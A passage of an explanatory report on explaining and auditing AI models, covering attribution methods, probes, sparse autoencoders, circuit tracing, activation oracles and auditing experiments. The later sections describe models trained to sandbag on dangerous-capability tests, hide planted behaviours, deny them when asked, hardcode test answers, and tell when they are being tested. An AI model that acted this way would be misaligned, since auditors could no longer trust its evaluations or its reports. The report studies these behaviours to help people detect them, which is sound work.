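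If a model uses only income, completeness means that income's contribution is the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. If she scores 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the contribution is 0.1. The score might rise with income around her level in one such model and fall in another, while scores at incomes further from hers keep the average at 0.5 in both. The explanation is 0.1 in both cases, although a higher income would help her in the first model and hurt her in the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

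Bilodeau and colleagues put this in terms of statistical testing. Suppose an analyst has to decide from the contribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income. Let specificity be her chance of being right when it rises, and sensitivity her chance when it falls, each for the model on which she does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as a score that depends on a feature and one that ignores it.

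The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range the analyst is asking about, and a single distant training example is enough. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models such as the loan formula don't, and most attribution methods work for them. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which reliably detect the effect of a small enough change.

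Since the bound concerns the worst model, SHAP could still do well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure its actual effect, then compared that effect with the explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

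Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ruishan Liu and others concluded that cancer trial eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The conclusion may be true, but a Shapley value near zero doesn't establish it.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula gives each random query a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five queries have about a 92% chance of finding it (1 − 0.6⁵). If ten features may have to change together, the analyst needs roughly 20,000 queries, and a provider may not allow an outsider that many.

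### Recent tests with known answers

Researchers still haven't agreed on how to score explanations of ordinary models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that there is no true attribution to compare an explanation with, and that debugging a model and complying with a regulation require different tests. One option is to remove the features a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets, but only someone with the training data and code can do that.

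Another option is to make a known change to the input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features of a model's activations instead of its raw input. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, extracts these features. The test used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one edit and measured how well SHAP distinguished the affected features from a random selection of others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. So even this recent version of the method can detect insertions fairly well but miss removals.

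### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand from the start, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few meaningful facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, which requires more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of these facts wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is just as accurate as COMPAS.

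Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" in some cases. If the simple model used as an explanation matched the complicated one perfectly, nobody would need the complicated one. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. A simple model can also predict the decisions well while relying on different factors. Rudin criticises the news organisation ProPublica for approximating COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and then accusing COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks COMPAS may instead rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

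The main dispute is over accuracy. Krishna and colleagues take the common view that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simple ones. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable, at least for data made up of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and she gained much more by using interpretable models to find and correct errors in the data. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also reject the idea that a model can't be both accurate and explainable, but they distinguish transparency from understanding, since a person can inspect every branch of a large decision tree and still be unable to follow it.

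Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data like the lender's. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build in some interpretability there without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one attempt, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes to the result. Its maps of these contributions changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. Building interpretability into a chatbot is much harder, because a conversation doesn't come as a short list of meaningful facts. Researchers have mostly tried to understand language models by studying the features and circuits inside finished ones.

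Rudin's argument about imperfect copies also doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The statement that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment is exactly true of the loan formula, and the lender can check it by rerunning the formula. Wachter and colleagues rely on this when they argue that people can understand and contest a decision without anyone examining the model's internal workings. If the lender cites two missed payments and the applicant missed only one, she has grounds to object, whether or not she has a legal right to an explanation.

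But a true counterfactual may still be bad advice, because it holds all other facts constant. Someone who changes jobs to earn more, for example, also goes back to zero years with her employer. Wachter and colleagues suggest describing such changes together. A single counterfactual also can't show that the lender treated her fairly. As with Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer, showing that requires a second decision for comparison, such as the model's decision on the same application with only the sex changed.

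## Reading a language model's internal computation

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual which change would have altered a decision, but not how the model arrived at it. To learn how a language model arrives at its output, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They hypothesize that a pattern in these numbers represents something, such as Texas. Then they alter the pattern while the model is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

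To read a model's internal computation, researchers need its weights, software that can record and alter activations, and enough computing power to run the model many thousands of times. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this on a model with published weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released free software for it, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Customers of a closed service don't receive activations, so they can't test their own interpretations or repeat Anthropic's published experiments on Claude.

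After each layer, a language model has a list of a few thousand activations for every token, and most methods are attempts to interpret these lists.

### Linear probes

A linear probe works like the loan formula, with activations in place of facts about a borrower. The researcher collects some texts that have a certain property and some that don't, runs the model on them, and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits a weight for each number:

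score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A score above zero means the probe predicts the property. The language model's weights stay the same, and using the probe takes only one extra weighted sum per token.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model with 9 billion weights. They used about 4,000 requests for training and tested the probes on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test requests contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training set. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The probes were nearly perfect on both the training and test requests, which surprised the researchers.

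A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For instance, it might detect from the activations that a sum is written in French, even though the language doesn't affect the answer. A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, and found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A random network's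 activations still carry some information about the words it received, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the trained model were no different from 20 random ones, it would rank first by chance one time in 21, or just under 5% of the time. When the paper applies such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappear and many remaining effects shrink considerably. Adebayo and colleagues used the same idea when they randomised an image classifier to check its saliency maps.

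To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher can erase it. She removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) × w

The probe now gives every text the same score. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the model was probably using the information. If they don't change, the model may still have been using it, because there may be a second copy elsewhere. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate.

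### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts a researcher chose to look for. Inspecting individual neurons doesn't work well, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of a model's concepts without anyone specifying them in advance.

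The autoencoder is a small separate network. It turns the activations x for one token into a much longer list of feature values a₁ to a_m, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ by adding up fixed directions, one for each active feature, multiplied by the feature's value. In its basic form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance between them. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild them exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with feature values of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5 also rebuilds them exactly, but the penalty is only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the feature value slightly too low.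 If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a value of 4.95 instead of 5.

Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active. If those texts all concern Texas, they label the feature "Texas". They can test the label by switching the feature on or off while the model processes a different text and seeing whether the output changes to match.

Nobody has a true list of a language model's features to compare with the autoencoder's list, so the list's accuracy is hard to judge. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. A feature with a sensible label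 is therefore not good evidence of how a model works until somebody has changed the feature and checked the effect on the model.

The Google DeepMind team tested probes on harmful requests to find out whether autoencoders were useful in practice. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful autoencoder features to be less easily misled by accidental patterns than one that used every activation. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

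Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. It did worse on new requests too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. They give several possible reasons for the poor results, including that the autoencoder may be bad at learning the concept of harmful intent, or that the model may have no single concept of it, in which case the probe on the original activations succeeds by combining many other concepts.

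The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have relied on those differences, so the team cleaned up the data before comparing the methods. They think they could have found the problem in other ways given more time, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for accidental correlations and poor data.

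The team made autoencoder research a lower priority, citing several other negative results as well as its own. By December 2025, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, in favour of work that it can check on practical tasks with current models.

### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to show how a model gets from one active feature to the next, which a list of active features doesn't show. The method uses a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses them to predict the output of part of the model.

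1. The researchers train the transcoder to imitate the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Its loss again combines an error term with a penalty on active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, they used up to 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those parts, which gives them a "replacement model". On a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was very confident.
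3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add correction terms that make up the difference between the two models. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens from which it takes information. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its value by the strength of the connection. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.
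5. They remove the parts of the graph that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
6. They alter features in the original model to see whether the graph's predictions hold.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

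When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. As in the small network that flags joint loan applications, an analyst who found one mechanism could easily have missed the other.

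They also asked the model to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such signs of planning in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say they chose these examples from the cases where their method worked. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they described only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

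Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence a graph assigns to one feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, and found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers. Experiments on the original model can also look more convincing than they are. To suppress a feature, the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some of the effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's final answer as the most important test.

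The method fails on some prompts because the researchers copy the attention pattern without explaining it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that B was next to the correct answer. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with misspellings and random capitals, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were correction terms, which nobody can interpret. An auditor would probably care more about that prompt than the one about Dallas.

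In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler by training small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. This could make a new model easier to understand, but it doesn't explain one already trained in the usual way.

### Turning activations into words

Other methods translate activations directly into language. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

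For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would alter the activations at the final layer. They average this over many token positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table J. The model already has a table U that converts its final activations into a score for every token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is

scores = U × J × h

The researcher reads off the words with the highest scores. Averaging across prompts is important because the result from a single prompt would mix the concept itself with how the model was using it in that prompt.

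In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer only counted to five, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether such readings matter, the researchers swapped only the parts of the activations that correspond to two words. When they suppressed all activations of this kind, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this with a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes a few of its contents available to many processes at once, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

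In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also treats the rest of the model as linear, so it may miss concepts whose effects differ greatly between contexts. Outsiders can try the lens on models with published weights, and *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one such model.

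The lens produces a list of words, while an activation oracle answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. They record activations v from the original model, then give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's own computation, they add one recorded list of activations to those of each placeholder:

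h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The last part rescales v to the same length as h, so that unusually large or small activations don't cause trouble. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Its tasks were to answer questions about the instructions the original model had received, classify the text, or predict the words before or after it. Training took 10 hours of computing on a high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a faster chip for one with 70 billion.

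A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle has read more from the activations than the input text. If the activations come from a film review and the question is whether the critic liked the film, the oracle might reconstruct the review and answer from that. A better test is to ask about something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. They asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food and sport.

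For the models with published weights, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies without the special training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they were right 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, so they had learned something from the weights. But the fine-tuned models with published weights gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

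Oracles are more useful when a model won't answer. Karvonen and colleagues also studied models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

It was still wrong four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess, and that nobody has trained them to express doubt, so a user can't tell a guess from a reliable answer. An oracle also doesn't explain how it arrived at its answer. It is a second model that the user doesn't understand, so she needs some other way to check its answers.

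*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that oracles are hard to evaluate because they might be reconstructing the text. It proposes giving them activations from several layers and tokens at once and training them on better conversations. According to the paper, the largest improvements are likely to come from a better version of the training task that needs no human labels. So far, that task has been predicting nearby words.

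### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Finding out what has changed in a model is often easier than understanding all of it. A company might take a model with published weights, fine-tune it on private data and release the result. Someone with both sets of weights can run the two models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 ordinary texts from the web that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

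δⱼ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They interpreted the average in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever concept it receives, and they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For one model, which had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investing". When they used the second method and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to get higher returns.

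They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An AI agent received the method's results, could ask the models up to five questions, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model, which knew the answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. A second agent, which could ask 50 questions but had no information about the activations, did so for 39%. The first agent earned a grade of at least 4, which required specific details, for 30% of the models, and the second did for 1%.

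To find out what the difference does, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text. The results support their explanation that the models had overfitted. If every fine-tuning example is about finance, a model can reduce its error by always favouring finance, whatever the text is about.

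The method therefore works less well when the fine-tuning data is varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

The traces don't always vanish, though. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and their oracle on models whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary conversation. Both averaged a grade of 2, which meant identifying the right subject but not that the advice was bad. Minder and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour in a model through narrow fine-tuning may make it unrealistically easy to find.

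### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can see this text can read it without special tools. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a long written calculation can be how the model gets its answer rather than just a commentary on it. But the model also does a lot of computation between words, and this never appears in the text.

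Suppose a user asks a hard question and adds that she thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C, but answers A when she leaves out the remark, the remark changed the answer. Written reasoning that only gives arguments for C then leaves out a real cause of the answer. Researchers can also edit the reasoning or cut it short. If the final answer stays the same whatever they change, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies that found written reasoning often doesn't match the model's computation.

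Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a case in which the model already had a target answer and worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate result that would lead there. If the target is 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5, for example, the model would write 0.8 for the previous step, whether or not that was correct. A reader who checked only that 0.8 × 5 is 4 would find nothing wrong.

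Reading a model's activations can sometimes reveal information missing from its text. When Gurnee and colleagues ran safety tests on Claude models, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing the corresponding activation patterns could expose harmful behaviour that was otherwise hidden, so someone who read only the model's original answers could have concluded that it was safe.

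## Experiments in which auditors look for planted behaviours

An auditor who reads only a model's answers can miss something that its activations would reveal. But better questions might have revealed it too, so such cases don't settle how much access auditors need. Researchers can test this more directly by training a defect into a model, giving auditors different tools, and counting how often auditors identify the defect with each tool.

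Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter, and she will tend to miss failures that depend on an unusual trigger. A developer who knows her test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, she could search for failures automatically and use further training to reveal abilities the model doesn't normally show.

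Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need to be able to query the model. The same training data or code can produce many different models, so an auditor who reads only the data or the code can't tell how the released model behaves. Queries test the released model itself without exposing trade secrets or personal data, and a regulator can use one standard test on many companies' systems and repeat it after every update.

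Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting much earlier. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test to decide what further access to give. The regulator first decides what to presume, for example that a hiring tool doesn't discriminate, and how often it will tolerate a wrong verdict. The evidence needed to overturn the presumption then determines what the auditor should see.

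Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur agree that auditors should be able to query the system, and that some audits need more access than that. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever a system calls for close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add to it only as the audit's question requires. The weakest part of Cen and Alur's case is their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This assumes that the system behaves the same way when an auditor is querying it, and some of the experiments below use models built to break that assumption.

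### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, which has published weights, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code containing the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution.

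Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used conversations from which another model had edited out the confessions. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions.

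The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and change the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

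| What the agent could do besides chat | Access this requires | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary queries | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many plain texts | Control over the raw input | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | Control over the raw input | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's answer, many times over | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
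| Use any one of these three tools without help | The same as above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | Ordinary queries | 30.9% |
| Compare normal answers with answers steered towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three most successful versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time and returned all the results together. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools worked no better than chat.

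The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model's answers in some direction. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for the rest. No tool, black-box or white-box, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models.

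The winning tool's lead also depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviours. On models trained on documents, the tool, which has the model continue plain text, succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. This makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to produce another one when it continues plain text. But a developer is unlikely to have trained its model on thousands of documents about a defect that nobody has found yet.

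The scoring was also generous, since the agent could make nine false accusations and still succeed. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment didn't measure how often each tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues had also adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the half with weaker training against confession, which may make the tools look somewhat better on that half.

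### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by giving the tools' output directly to a language model and asking it for guesses. Some tools that revealed useful evidence in these tests did little to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three main reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without help, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of writing them.

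Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found the model that puts animal welfare first in 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

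The agent also struggled to turn clues into hypotheses. For the model that stores test answers in its code, the sparse autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This would have helped an investigator who already suspected this kind of cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

A white-box tool can therefore score low because the investigator is poor as well as because the tool is. The agent did follow the clue in one case, where the target was a model that argues against AI regulation when a specific law comes up. Using chat alone, the agent exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

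A later tool may have removed the lead held by black-box tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add this adapter to a new model from the same family, but needs access to the model's weights. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues put the next best tool at 53%, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for plain-text completion, so the adapter and plain-text completion are probably about equal.

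### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave human auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbagged on a test for dangerous abilities could be released to the public with too few safeguards.

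A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To prove that a model was underperforming, the red team trained it to do well only if the input contained a password. Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights, imitated the answers of a model with 8 billion weights unless a certain string of unused tokens came first. Oak underperformed only on computer security exercises, and its password was to indent the list of available software tools by two spaces instead of the usual four.

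The other three models were harmless, but the red team made two of them behave oddly to attract suspicion. Blue-team members estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, first when they were not allowed to train the models and then when they were.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training was allowed | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
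| Oak | Sandbagging on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

After 160 hours of work, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It recommended Cedar as the only one of the five fit for release. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to reproduce a weaker model's actual output, including the probabilities of each word. Yew drew suspicion because the team expected a larger model to do better, although it was a copy of the small model the team was using as a trusted comparison. (Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules required 90% confidence to win.)

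The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and raised its score to two out of five. It fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test question and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score rose above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security exercises. Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

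This supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that auditors need to look inside the model. The blue team could read activations in the first phase, and its linear probes for deception correctly gave high readings on Cedar. But similar probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. The team exposed Cedar only when it could change the weights. A provider could let auditors do that through a fine-tuning service without handing over the weights.

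Training is also better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on a single example from the right test always brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on the relevant tasks before measuring what it can do. This gives a safer estimate of its abilities even if nobody can tell whether it was hiding them. They warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than those a model conceals for other reasons.

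### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave models a piece of information to use but not reveal. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word. Another obeyed a coded instruction in the prompt, such as one to answer in three sentences. A third gave advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that it knew the user's sex.

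The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the secret word or the user's sex, or five at the coded instruction. The models usually refused to reveal their secrets when asked directly. The best tools were again black-box. When the auditor wrote the start of the answer, such as "My secret is:", and had the model finish the sentence, the auditor found the coded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time. Having the model write the user's next message worked similarly well. No method worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

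White-box tools also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. A model has to use its secret to give a hint or adapt its advice, so the secret is more likely to appear in its activations when it does either. It can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little for a white-box tool to find.

These results depended on how Cywiński and colleagues trained the models. In their first draft, the models that knew a secret word or the user's sex had learned only from examples involving the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the word. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had similarly found that the secret word often stood out in a model's middle and later layers. When Cywiński and colleagues added ten ordinary conversations for every example involving the secret, most of the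 white-box tools' advantage in finding the word disappeared.

### Why the results differ

The black-box tools that worked best all get around training that teaches a chatbot to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant. That training may not apply when the chatbot has to continue a plain text, write the user's message or finish a sentence that someone else began. Cedar, by contrast, only had to make ordinary mistakes to conceal its behaviour, rather than refuse to say something, and it made them in whatever role the auditor gave it.

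The auditors in the sandbagging game, the blue team, also faced a red team that was trying to fool them. The red team chose which tests to include and prepared harmless models to look as if they were sandbagging. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models and flagged none of the harmless ones. Neither AuditBench nor the secret-keeping experiment included harmless models as decoys, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the blue team's.

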